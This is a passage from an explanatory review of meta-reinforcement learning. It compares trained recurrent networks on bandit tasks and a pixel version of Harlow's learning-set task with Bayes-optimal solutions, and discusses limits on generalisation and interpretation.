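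Wang and colleagues trained the network only on baselines of 0 to 0.1, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5. They then froze its weights and tested it on the gaps as well, from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.3 to 0.4, where it also matched its choices to the rewards.

This rules out the possibility that the network memorised a separate response for each training value, but it tests only interpolation. Each gap is 0.1 wide and has training values on both sides, so any policy that varies smoothly with the reward rate would also handle the values in between. The test also kept the same rule for how neglected arms recover and the same sum of the baselines. Changing the sum to 0.8, or making arms worse when neglected, would have been a much harder test of the learned algorithm.

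### Networks that never saw a change in training

In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) tested whether networks trained only on stable bandits can cope when the arms swap reward probabilities. They used simple recurrent networks with 48 units and no gates. In every training game, one arm paid with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.05, and the arms never swapped within a game. They trained 50 ordinary networks and compared them with networks that had computation noise, a random number added to each unit's input sum at every step, both during and after training. All weights stayed frozen during the tests.

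The noisy and noise-free networks both played the training task optimally. When the arms' reward probabilities swapped halfway through a 50-trial game, the noisy networks soon moved to the other arm, while the noise-free networks mostly stuck with the old one.

Sticking with the old arm is close to the ideal policy for the problems these networks trained on, even though it looks like a failure to learn. The running count that guides ideal play on linked arms grows by 0.9 per trial here, reaching about 22 after 25 trials. After the swap it shrinks at the same rate, so it returns to zero only around the end of the game. A Bayes-optimal player for the training distribution would therefore spend nearly the whole second half on the wrong arm. The noisy networks do better here because they depart from that policy.

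Findling and Wyart also tested the networks on two bandits that had not appeared in training, each in separate games. The stable bandit had reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the volatile one swapped the same two probabilities every 25 trials. The noisy networks scored well above the noise-free ones in the volatile games, and their fitted learning rate was higher there than in the stable games. The noise-free networks did not adjust their learning rate in this way. So a network's learning rate can rise with volatility even if the network never trained on volatility.

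A likely explanation is that noise makes memory unreliable. Random errors build up in what the network has stored, so during training it can't rely on a long record of old outcomes and has to keep responding to new ones. This habit reduces performance only slightly on stable bandits and happens to suit changing ones. Findling and Wyart argue that the noise also helps directly by pushing the network out of a settled preference. When they switched off the noise after training, networks trained with it took longer to change arms. They also found that the noise affecting the choice was larger when the network made a larger update, as it does after a surprise. Noise added only after training did not have this pattern, so training must have shaped how the noise acts.

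Dropout, which silences random units during training, also helped after a swap, but a bonus for varied choices did not. This suggests that the benefit comes from disturbing the network's memory, not from making its final choice more random.

Findling and Wyart found a similar advantage for noisy networks in a task without bandits, where symbols predict which of two actions will be rewarded. The networks were trained on one symbol at a time and then tested on sequences of different symbols. Noise-free networks used only the first symbol, while noisy networks combined the symbols in the sequence and chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 92% for the ideal calculation.

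The transfer has limits. The noise worked best at a moderate level, but Findling and Wyart could identify that level only from performance on the changed tasks, so someone who didn't know what change was coming could not have used this method to set it. The best level was also about twice as high for the symbols as for the bandits. Findling and Wyart chose tests that each added one source of uncertainty to a familiar problem with two actions, and they do not claim that noise would replace dedicated exploration methods in larger problems.

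When Findling and Wyart trained networks on the volatile bandit, noisy and noise-free networks did about equally well, and both adjusted their learning rates. Training at a single volatility may be enough to produce this adjustment. They cite Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in which gated networks trained at one nonzero volatility adjusted their learning rates to others. Noise therefore matters mainly when the reward probabilities stay fixed throughout training.

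*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports that, across diverse tasks, recurrent networks trained with noise often perform best when tested at about the same noise level. This typically happens when the noise enters before a unit's activation function, as in Findling and Wyart's networks, while networks trained with noise after that function perform best without any. The slower switching after noise is removed might therefore reflect a general dependence on training conditions, with no special connection to uncertainty. However, one of Findling and Wyart's controls is evidence against this explanation, because removing the noise improved performance in networks trained and tested on the same volatile bandit.

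Nearly all these tasks have two linked arms, so a player learns about both by pulling either one. When arms drift independently, a player must go back to a neglected arm to find out whether it has improved. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, trained 24 network designs on drifting bandits with four such arms. An LSTM with computation noise had the lowest regret, and 30 trained copies of it did about as well as 31 people on the same 300-trial problem.

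The networks reached that level with a different strategy. They changed arms on 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for people. In fitted models, people favoured arms whose value had become uncertain. The networks slightly avoided those arms, even though reward probabilities had drifted in every training problem, and had a stronger tendency to repeat earlier choices. Their internal activity resembled a policy of staying with an arm while it yields good rewards and leaving when it doesn't.

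## Harlow's object-choice task with new pictures

A bandit's arms stay the same between episodes, and only their payouts change. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiment, published in 1949 as *The Formation of Learning Sets*, the options changed too. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one covering food and the other an empty well. The monkey moved one object and kept any food under it. Harlow then shuffled the objects between left and right and let the monkey choose again, with the food always under the same object. In what became the standard procedure, the experimenter brings in two new objects after six trials.

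Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on more than 90% in the last 112. The first choice between two new objects can only be a guess, so the second trial is the earliest that can show learning, and accuracy on it became the most common measure, according to *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019). Which object covered the food was arbitrary in every problem, so the monkeys can't have improved by remembering earlier answers. They had become better at learning about a new pair, and Harlow called this a learning set.

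The shuffling matters because a monkey that finds food under the left-hand object can't yet know whether the food goes with the object or the side. If it assumes the food goes with the side, its next choice is right only when the objects stay where they were. Harlow found such errors in his records. He also found monkeys that kept returning to a wrong object, and monkeys that tried the other object after a success.

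Harlow made a fairly narrow claim about what the monkeys had acquired. Thomas quotes him on "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters", and the restriction to frequently encountered situations also applies to a network trained on one family of problems.

### One guess is enough

Wang and colleagues adapted the task for recurrent networks in 2016 and used it again with small changes in 2018. They replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen. Choosing the right picture gave a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong one gave a reward of -1. At the start of each episode, the program randomly set which picture was right.

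An ideal player picks either picture on the first trial. If it earns 1, the player keeps choosing it wherever it appears, and otherwise the player switches to the other picture for good. The expected reward on the first trial is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0,$$

and every later trial earns 1. An episode of $T$ trials is therefore worth $T - 1$ on average, which gives 9 for the ten-trial episodes of 2016 and 5 for the six-trial episodes of 2018. A player who ignores the pictures, for instance by always going left, averages zero.

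Psychologists call this policy win-stay, lose-shift. It does poorly on the hard linked bandit, but the picture task is in effect a linked bandit with probabilities of 1 and 0, so no outcome is misleading. A loss on the first trial is as informative as a win because it shows that the other picture is the right one.

Like the other linked bandits, the task therefore poses no conflict between exploring and exploiting. It tests one-shot memory. The network has to store the picture it saw and the reward it received on one trial, keep that information through several unrelated actions, and recognise the same picture when it reappears, perhaps on the other side. Researchers disagree about whether a rule this short amounts to a learning algorithm.

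### From pixels to a choice

The bandit networks received a few numbers per trial. In this task, the network receives an 84-by-84-pixel image and can turn its view about 4.4 degrees left or right, or stay still.

1. A cross appears in the middle of the simulated screen. The network earns 0.2 for holding the cross in the centre of its view for four time steps.
2. The cross disappears, and two photographs appear on the left and right, each 34 pixels square. They come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for research on computer vision.
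3. The network turns until one photograph is near the centre of its view. This counts as its choice, and it receives 1 or −1.
4. Both photographs disappear. Ten time steps later the cross returns.

The network can turn all the way round, but the screen spans only 65 degrees, so an untrained network easily loses sight of it. An episode ends after its last trial or after 3,600 steps, whichever comes first. A fully trained network takes 20 to 30 steps per trial.

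Image-processing layers condense each view before it reaches the LSTM. These layers start untrained and learn from the same rewards as the rest of the network. The outer algorithm therefore has to use only these rewards to train the network to interpret images, steer, look at the cross and apply the rule.

The pictures in the training episodes came from a set of 1,000. For the tests, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and used a separate set of 1,000 new pictures. The training pictures came back many times, but a picture that was right in one episode was equally likely to be right or wrong in the next, so memorising which pictures had been rewarded was useless. The separate test set checks whether the network had still learned to recognise only the training pictures.

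Experiments with monkeys suggest that changing which objects are right can matter more than having many objects. In a 1955 study that Medin reviews, five monkeys practised on only four objects, in every pairing and with each object sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then did very well on new objects straight away. But in a 1968 study, monkeys whose practice problems were all new later outperformed monkeys that had mostly practised on repeated ones, so variety helped as well. Wang and colleagues did not vary the size of their training set, so their results don't show how many pictures a network needs.

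The networks that mastered the task chose at chance on the first trial and picked the right picture almost every time from the second trial on, whichever picture they had tried first. By contrast, Medin reports that experienced monkeys usually did better after a wrong first choice than after a right one, although either outcome shows which picture is right.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the reward input with the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and found comparable results on this task and several others. That makes sense for this task because the expected reward on the first trial is zero, so the prediction error equals the reward, and the network needs no further information after that.

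### Most training runs failed

Most networks did not reach maximum performance. In 2016, Wang and colleagues searched for the best training settings and then ran them with many different seeds. With a single LSTM, 26% of the seeds reached ceiling performance. With two stacked LSTMs, a design from earlier work on maze navigation, 43% did. In 2018, they trained 50 networks with a single LSTM of 256 units, and 14 (28%) reached the maximum. The two single-LSTM figures are similar, so a success rate of about one in four seems typical of that design with those settings.

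The learning curves in the 2018 paper average only the 14 successful networks, as the figure's caption states. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that all their networks could reach full performance, and on the journal's reporting form that they excluded no data, but neither statement fits this simulation.

They also aligned the curves before averaging. For each network, they found the point where accuracy rose above chance and the point where it approached the ceiling, and plotted accuracy at six stages in between. This is a reasonable way to combine fast and slow learners, but it guarantees that average accuracy climbs from near chance to near perfect, because they defined the stages by that climb. The resemblance to Harlow's curves is therefore informative only for the pattern across the six trials of an episode.

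The successful networks took a median of 3,413 episodes (range 1,810 to 29,080) to get past the initial difficulties of seeing and steering. They then took a median of 4,875 more (range 1,500 to 82,760) to go from above-chance play to maximum performance. Training ran in 32 parallel threads, and these counts are probably per thread. If so, the second median corresponds to about 156,000 episodes in total, compared with the few hundred problems that Harlow's monkeys needed.

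Monkeys come to the task with a working visual system and usually some practice at moving objects for food. The comparison isn't entirely unfair to the network, though, because the 4,875 episodes begin only once it can steer well enough to choose above chance.

Wang and colleagues don't say where the other 36 networks got stuck. Choosing randomly between the pictures scores 50% on their scale, and even the successful networks spent much of their early training at 0%. If a network never learned to face the screen, its failure doesn't show whether it could have learned the rule.

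Researchers who compared animal species had a similar problem. Thomas describes a comparison in which a rat chose correctly on only 60% of second trials after 1,800 visual problems. When he and a colleague later had rats pick the odd one out among scented balls, three rats averaged 81% correct on the second trials of problems 16 to 60. The two tasks differ in other ways, but poor eyesight probably explains much of the earlier result.

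### A simplified version by another programmer

Michaël Trazzi, then finishing a master's degree, tried to reproduce the picture task in 2019 and described the attempt on the blog of FloydHub, a cloud platform for machine learning. He started from the published simulation but removed most of the difficulty. His program recognised the two photographs and gave the network only their identity numbers, from a set of 42. A single action completed the choice, and the view returned to the centre automatically. The network, an LSTM with 48 units, trained in a single thread because software conflicts stopped Trazzi from running several in parallel.

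He trained five seeds for about 10,000 episodes each, which took three days. Right choices earned 5 points, so ideal play would earn 25 points per episode, while random play would average zero. One seed never got above zero. Three others peaked at 6, 8 and 10 points, but their training was unstable. The best seed improved steadily and then levelled off at about 10. If wrong choices lost as many points as right ones earned, 10 points corresponds to 70% correct on the five trials after the first.

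Trazzi suspected that the LSTM was too small, but also mentioned the single thread and a possible bug in his code. The short training seems at least as likely a cause. His networks mastered another task from the same paper, but only after 8,000 to 12,000 episodes with no visible progress. Wang and colleagues had trained for about 100,000 episodes in each of 32 threads. Trazzi's result is therefore weak evidence against theirs. It does suggest that vision and steering are not the only obstacles, since his task required neither and his networks still struggled with the rule.

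His version also couldn't test transfer to new pictures. Each identity number had its own input to the network, so a picture left out of training would have used connections that training had never adjusted.

### What the network might remember instead

Wang and colleagues conclude that after one outcome their network "binds a complex, unfamiliar image to a specific task role", but a network could play near-perfectly from the second trial on without remembering either picture. Trazzi's program told its 42 photographs apart by their average pixel value alone. A network could similarly compare the brightness of the two pictures, store whether the lighter or the darker one was right on the first trial, and choose by brightness from then on. This would work for any two new pictures that differ in brightness.

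To exclude simpler strategies, which they don't specify, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a variant in which the right picture stays the same throughout the episode but a new wrong picture appears on every trial. The network again performed at chance on the first trial and near ceiling afterwards. They report this result without showing the data.

The brightness trick does not work reliably in this variant, because the right picture may be lighter than its first partner and darker than its second. If all three pictures differ in brightness, the comparison changes direction only when the right picture is the middle one, which happens a third of the time. A player who relies on the comparison therefore gets two thirds of second trials right, well below the ceiling.

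The variant also prevents a player from solving the task by remembering only the picture it chose on the first trial. If that picture was wrong, it never comes back, and the player can't tell which of the two pictures on the second trial was the unchosen one from before. A player that guesses in those cases is correct on 75% of all second trials.

But the variant creates its own shortcut. Only the right picture reappears, so a player can choose whichever picture looks familiar and ignore the rewards. Medin describes monkeys that used similar cues. Some learned to choose whichever object was new on the second trial, and others used familiarity from their home cages to choose correctly on the first trial. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether their networks relied on familiarity by withholding the reward input from networks trained on the variant, as they did with the bandits.

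In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues mention a harder version from 2017 that prevents this shortcut. One picture appears on every trial, and the other is always new. At the start of the episode, the program randomly sets whether the recurring picture is the right or wrong choice. The player therefore needs to combine familiarity with the rewards to tell which picture is right.

The table below gives second-trial accuracy for players with different kinds of memory. The calculation assumes that the first choice is random, both pictures on the first trial are new, and brightness is unrelated to a picture's role.

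| What the player remembers | Original task | New wrong picture on every trial | Recurring picture may be right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the lighter or darker picture was right | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Which pictures have appeared before, but no rewards | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the picture chosen first, and its reward | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Both pictures, and which was right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

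Only the 2017 version distinguishes a full memory from all three simpler ones, and only on the second trial. From the third trial on, a player can choose correctly using only a general sense of familiarity and one stored fact, whether the familiar picture is the right one. Over ten trials that player would earn 8 points on average, against 9 for the ideal player, so a high total score would not show that a system has a full memory. Wang and colleagues report that their system could solve this version, but they give no accuracy for individual trials.

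Even the full memory in the last row can be quite crude, because a network that stored the average colour of both pictures could usually tell them from new ones. In both variants, Wang and colleagues trained networks on the changed task instead of testing networks already trained on the original. The results therefore show that this kind of network can learn to remember individual pictures when the task requires it, but not that the networks trained on the original task did so. Testing those networks on the first variant with their weights frozen would have been more informative, because a network that compares brightness would drop to about 67%.

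Medin had similar doubts about the monkeys. He argued that they might generalise their expectations of reward from the objects of one problem to those of the next, and that forming a learning set need not involve complex abstraction.

### The rule stayed the same

The learned procedure carried over to pictures that were absent from training. The bandit experiments could not show this, because their arms never changed. The pictures were new only in a limited sense, since the new and familiar pictures came from the same collection and appeared at the same size in the same two places. Wang and colleagues don't compare accuracy on the two sets, so their results would not reveal a small drop on the new pictures.

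Everything else in the test was the same as in training. There were always two pictures, the reward depended on the picture and never on which side it appeared, and the correct picture always gave a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The network could therefore store all of this in its weights. Within an episode, it only had to learn which picture was correct.

With three pictures, two candidates would remain after a wrong first choice, so "switch to the other one" would no longer identify which picture to choose. The player would have to keep track of which pictures it had eliminated. If the reward depended on the side instead of the picture, a network that kept applying its rule to the pictures would average zero, however many trials it had.

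It is harder to predict how the network would respond if the two pictures swapped roles partway through an episode. On the earlier linked bandits, unexpected losses were a normal part of the evidence. In the picture task, the right picture never brought a loss during training, so the outer algorithm never trained the network's response to one. The network might switch immediately, as win-stay, lose-shift would, or it might keep choosing the picture it had stored after the first trial. Once the network has identified the right picture, both strategies earn the same reward in every training episode.

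Harlow did test his monkeys on such changes. In the last 112 problems, he followed each choice between two objects with a reversal, in which the other object became the right one. In a passage that Medin quotes, he wrote that an experienced monkey could learn any problem of either kind "with the greatest of ease". Wang and colleagues left the reversals out of their version, so their networks reproduce only the part of Harlow's experiment in which the right object stays the same.

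## Comparing trained networks with the exact Bayesian solution

In the picture task, a network that stores only which brightness was right can score as well as one that stores both pictures, so the score can't be used to tell which procedure the network uses. Similarly, a network whose regret on bandits is close to that of the Gittins index may or may not track anything like a belief state. To find out, researchers have used problems small enough to solve exactly and compared both the networks' activations and their choices with the Bayesian solution.

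### Why training should lead to the Bayesian answer

Ortega and colleagues begin with prediction, where the argument is simplest. Suppose a program draws a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, uniformly between 0 and 1, hides it from the network and flips the coin repeatedly. Before each flip, the network outputs $q$, its predicted probability of heads. Its log loss is $-\log q$ if the coin lands heads and $-\log(1-q)$ if it lands tails, so the loss is largest when the network is confident and wrong.

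Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same flips, and let $p$ be the share of them in which the next flip is heads. The network's average loss at this point is

$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. The network never observes $\theta$, but $p$ already contains the right inference about it, because coins that favour heads produce more of the sequences that begin with heads. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

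$$p = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,h+1}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,h}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Bayes' rule gives this prediction. Out of every 1,200 sequences, about 100 begin with heads, heads, tails, and about 60 of those continue with heads, which matches the formula's 3/5. A network that fits these frequencies makes Bayesian predictions, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

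The order of the flips doesn't matter, so two counts are enough. After ten flips there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible pairs of counts. Statisticians call this pair a sufficient statistic because it holds all the information from past flips that helps predict future ones. The first three rows of this table show that the latest prediction alone is not enough.

| Heads | Tails | Probability of heads on the next flip | The same probability after one more head |
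|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In those three rows, the network should make the same prediction now but respond differently to the next head, so its activations must differ across the rows. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must therefore carry information equivalent to the counts.

Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM units on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips and plotted its activations in two dimensions. The points formed a lattice much like a diagram of the possible counts of heads and tails, and sequences with the same counts in different orders led to nearby points. They compared the two pictures by eye and did not measure how closely they matched.

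### From predictions to rewards

For bandits, the Bayes-optimal policy is the one that maximises average reward over the distribution of problems. Training maximises the same quantity, so the best possible network plays Bayes-optimally. Training is harder than it is for predicting coin flips, because the network's predictions don't affect how a coin lands, but its choices in a bandit problem determine which outcomes it sees. The outer algorithm therefore has to improve the network's choices while those choices determine what the network can learn from. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random choices and slowly making them less random.

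Training on reward also constrains the activations less than training on log loss does. With linked arms, the ideal choice depends only on which arm the running count favours, so a network can earn the maximum reward without representing how likely that choice is to be right. Even with independent arms, the network has to distinguish two histories only if they require different choices at some point.

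Networks trained on the same problems can learn different algorithms if their training signals differ. Suppose a teacher who knows the hidden parameters names the best arm on every trial, and the network is trained to predict the teacher's answer under log loss. If arm B is better in 40% of the cases that share a given history, the teacher names B in 40% of them, and the network should learn to output 0.4 for B. Ortega and colleagues show that a network that samples its choices from these predictions performs Thompson sampling. When Duan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Gittins index, the teacher used only the observed history, so its choices did not depend on information the network lacked.

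### What the argument assumes

The argument describes the best possible network, which training might not find. Three conditions have to hold.

The network has enough capacity. Twenty coin flips can produce at most 231 pairs of heads and tails counts, including the counts after earlier flips. If the order of the flips also mattered, the network might have to distinguish more than a million sequences after the last flip.

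Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that the outer algorithm finds the optimum, and earlier results support them. On Duan's largest bandit problems, reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that the same network could learn by imitation, and most of Wang's networks never mastered the picture task.

**The test problems come from the training distribution.** The optimum is optimal only for problems drawn in the same way.

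Even when all three hold, the network may store more than it needs. The loss doesn't penalise it for representing heads-tails and tails-heads with different activations if both lead to the right prediction. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore make the same predictions but organise their memories differently.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

In 2020, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. The prediction tasks included biased coins, three-sided dice and numbers drawn from bell curves with an unknown mean. In two of the bandits the arms gave rewards of 0 or 1, and in the other two the rewards followed bell curves. They trained ten LSTMs per task, each with 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits.

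For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact solution the same observations and compared the outputs using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. If the correct probability of heads is 0.6 and the network outputs 0.5, the divergence for that flip is 0.02. They summed the divergence over the 20 steps and averaged it over 500 episodes. For the bandits, they compared average total reward, because several policies can be equally good.

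The gaps were close to zero after training in both kinds of task, and Mikulik and colleagues call the two systems "virtually indistinguishable". Training runs that differed early on ended with nearly the same behaviour. They also trained networks without recurrence, which received only a window of recent steps, to find out what happens when a network can't represent the optimal policy. Short windows greatly reduced performance. With a window as long as the episode, these networks almost matched the LSTM in some tasks but not in others.

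The bandit result is slightly weaker than a comparison with Bayes-optimal play, because the comparison player used the Gittins index, which is only approximately optimal in short runs. Players can also earn similar average rewards while playing differently. A network that explores a little too much on some problems and too little on others could earn almost the same total as the index player.

### Making one system run on the other's states

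Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the network and the Bayesian solution also work the same way internally. They used a definition of simulation from theoretical computer science: one machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the same inputs lead to matching states and outputs.

Simulation can work in only one direction. For example, one coin predictor might store the full list of flips, while another stores only the counts of heads and tails. Each list translates into one pair of counts, and adding a flip to the list always matches adding 1 to a count, so the counting machine simulates the list machine. The reverse translation fails because the pair "two heads, one tail" corresponds to three different lists.

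The comparison with the LSTM took four steps.

1. They ran both systems on the same history. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms and the Bayesian player received the same choices and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's 64 or 512 activation values to the two to four directions in which they varied most, matching the number of values in the Bayesian statistic.
3. They trained a separate small network on 500 episodes to translate one system's states into the other's.
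4. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed when one system continued from a translated state.

Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian states hardly changed the outputs in either kind of task. When Bayesian states were translated into LSTM states, the states usually matched fairly well, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. The Bayesian solution therefore simulates the trained network well, but the reverse is not always true.

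Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network, like the list machine, keeps some information about order that it doesn't need. A translation trained to minimise error would then map each pair of counts to a point between several network states, where the network may never have been during training. Their method may add to the mismatch, because when they put a Bayesian state into the LSTM, they set only the two to four main directions and gave all the others their average values. In one of the bell-curve prediction tasks, the omitted directions accounted for 12% of the variation in the network's state.

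### Untrained networks also store the counts

In the bandits, the translated states were often about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts even without training the network. Mikulik and colleagues call this a reservoir effect. The share of variation in the two to four main directions doesn't distinguish trained from untrained networks either. It was 93% to 98% before training and 88% to 97% after, and it fell in ten of the 14 tasks.

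So being able to read a belief state out of a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses one. The outputs are more informative, because an untrained network does not turn the stored history into good predictions or choices. The same caution applies to Wang's Behrens task, where a linear readout recovered a Bayesian player's volatility estimate. A linear readout is less flexible than Mikulik's translator, but an untrained network would still have been a useful control.

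Reviewers of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* for the NeurIPS conference raised related doubts. One reviewer couldn't tell how much of the structural match came from the expressive translator. Another asked why anyone would expect a different result on such simple problems, and pointed out that the networks were tested only on the tasks they had trained on. This reviewer guessed that the mismatch in the reverse direction might matter on new kinds of task, where unnecessary details in the network's memory could affect its behaviour. A third was most surprised that the networks needed 100 million training steps to learn a two-armed bandit.

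These objections limit what the study shows, but the result is still useful. Policy training could have produced a rule that needs less computation and loses a little reward, as many of Norman and Clune's runs did on a different bandit. On Mikulik's problems, it came very close to the known optimum in all ten runs. The meta-review of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* questions whether problems with exact solutions resemble problems of practical importance. Experiments of this design can't resolve that question because they need an exact solution for comparison.

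### A control that receives the answer

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the same idea without reading the activations. They trained an ordinary recurrent network that kept its activations between attempts at a problem. They also trained a control network, resetting its activations after each attempt but giving it the problem's identity from the second attempt on. If both networks behave alike, they argue, the ordinary network's activations must carry a belief about the problem's identity.

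The first task was a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Both networks guessed on the first pull and chose correctly on the other nine, averaging 9.5 rewards out of 10. The second task was a corridor with a reward at one end. Both networks searched for it on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

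These tasks are too easy to support the conclusion. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so in the bandit it can follow win-stay, lose-shift, which also earns 9.5 and needs no memory. In the corridor, a network could keep moving in the direction of its last step and turn around when it reaches an end without a reward. That would also work on the second attempt if the network still receives the last action from the first. Equal scores therefore don't show that either network's activations encode a belief. A noisy bandit would be a better test, because a single outcome wouldn't identify the good arm.

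Alver and Precup also use the belief-state view to explain failures in other experiments. When rewards are rare, for example, a network receives little evidence about which problem it is in, so it can barely update its belief. This is plausible, but the outer algorithm also learns poorly when rewards are rare, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from poor final performance alone.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) assumes that recurrent policies can store their history. It examines how they combine moment-to-moment decisions into much longer-lasting strategies, a question that hardly arises in a bandit with 20 trials.

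### The order in which networks learn

Two learning procedures can reach the same answer but produce different errors along the way. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared trained LSTMs, which learn within an episode, with ordinary networks that learned one problem by changing their weights.

He used three kinds of problem. In the first, the network had to learn a linear function that responds strongly to some directions of the input and weakly to others. In the second, it learned a curve made of five waves of different frequencies. The third was a bandit with five arms and five contexts, where a visible label showed the current context. Each context had its own best arm, which gave a reward with probability 0.8, while the others did so with probability 0.2.

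| Problem | Comparison | Ordinary network | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Time to learn a direction with a 50 times weaker effect, relative to the stronger one | 9 times | 1.05 times |
| Curve | Time to learn the highest frequency, relative to the lowest | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Bandit | Time to learn the last context, relative to the first | about 400 times | 4.3 times |
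| Bandit, with a separate network for each context | The same | about 2 times | 3.9 times |

The ordinary network took so long on the bandit because its contexts shared some weights. Once it had learned to favour an arm in one context, it favoured that arm in the others too and stopped trying the other arms. The LSTM had trained on problems in which each context's best arm was drawn independently, and had learned to treat the contexts separately. Its factor of 4.3 is close to the 3.9 for separate LSTMs. Even separate networks have a factor above 1, because some context always happens to be learned last.

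Rabinowitz also calculated the exact Bayesian solution for the linear functions and an approximate one for the curves. Both solutions learned all the parts of a problem at about the same time, as the LSTM did. An LSTM trained on a single linear problem learned in the same staggered order as the ordinary network, so the difference does not come from the LSTM's architecture.

This is good evidence that the learned algorithm is not just a faster copy of the outer algorithm. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference in particular, because ordinary least squares, a standard method for fitting linear functions, would also learn strong and weak directions together. The pattern also takes time to develop. Early in training, Rabinowitz's LSTMs confused the contexts of the bandit and learned low frequencies well before high ones.

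### Problems outside the training distribution

When Wang and colleagues set out their method in 2016, they said that it should do well on problems from the training distribution or "slight modifications" of it. The optimality argument covers only the first part. For the prediction tasks, the reason is visible in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_{h} P(h)\,\ell(h).$$

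Here $h$ is a history, $P(h)$ is how often the training problems produce it, and $\ell(h)$ is the network's expected loss on the next step. A history that never occurs in training has zero weight, so two networks can both reach the minimum and still respond to that history completely differently.

Histories that are merely rare cause nearly the same problem. One of Mikulik's tasks used coins that mostly land tails, with the prior Beta(1, 5). Only one episode in 42,504 begins with 19 heads in a row, so a test with 500 episodes has about a 1% chance of including one. A network's predictions after such a run would therefore almost certainly have no effect on its measured gap. But if the network were tested on coins that always land heads, every episode would begin this way. The bandit comparisons have an additional limitation, because the trained network chose the arms and so produced few of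 the histories that a worse player would encounter.

A network that matches the Bayesian solution on every possible history can still do badly on a new distribution. After 19 heads and no tails, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is 0.80 under the Beta(1, 5) prior used in training and 0.95 under a uniform prior. The 0.80 is correct for the training coins but too low for coins that always land heads. Findling and Wyart's swapped arms are a more extreme case, since the ideal player for stable arms does badly on them.

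Rabinowitz's experiments contain an example of each kind of failure. An LSTM he trained on curves containing only the three higher frequencies did not fit the lower ones at all in a test. The exact Bayesian solution would also fail, because its prior rules those frequencies out. In the linear problems, the LSTM increasingly underestimated effects larger than about 95% of those in training. The exact solution would have learned these effects easily, since its prior allows them and the data contained very little noise. The network matched Bayesian inference only for effect sizes that were common in training, and when Rabinowitz trained it on larger effects, the limit moved up.

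Mikulik's networks trained on 20-step episodes and stayed close to the exact solution when episodes continued to 30 steps. Their match on the first 20 steps did not guarantee this. Ortega and colleagues warn that longer sequences can take a network into states it never reached in training, where its behaviour depends on how well it generalises.

Matching the Bayesian solution also does not make a network cautious when a problem is unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the relevant probabilities. People, by contrast, often avoid options whose probabilities they don't know. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that deliberately move agents away from the Bayes-optimal policy by making them sensitive to ambiguity, and reports that the changes worked in simple decision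 experiments.

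## When training produces exploration and when it produces a fixed choice

If episodes are short, or one arm is nearly always better, the Bayes-optimal policy for a family of bandits, which earns the most reward on average, may pull the same arm every time and ignore the rewards. A network that reaches this policy has trained successfully, although it never improves within an episode. But a network can also settle on a fixed choice when exploring would have earned much more. Both networks behave the same way in a test episode, so to tell them apart we have to work out how much more reward exploring would have earned.

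### What a test pull is worth

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) designed a bandit that makes this calculation easy. One arm always pays 0. The other has a mean payout $\mu$, drawn at the start of each episode from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each reward from this second arm varies around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and an episode has $T$ pulls. A larger $\sigma_p$ makes the problems more varied, and a larger $\sigma_l$ makes each one slower to learn.

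Only pulls of the uncertain arm give any information. Lange and Sprekeler consider a player who pulls that arm $n$ times, estimates its mean and then stays with whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

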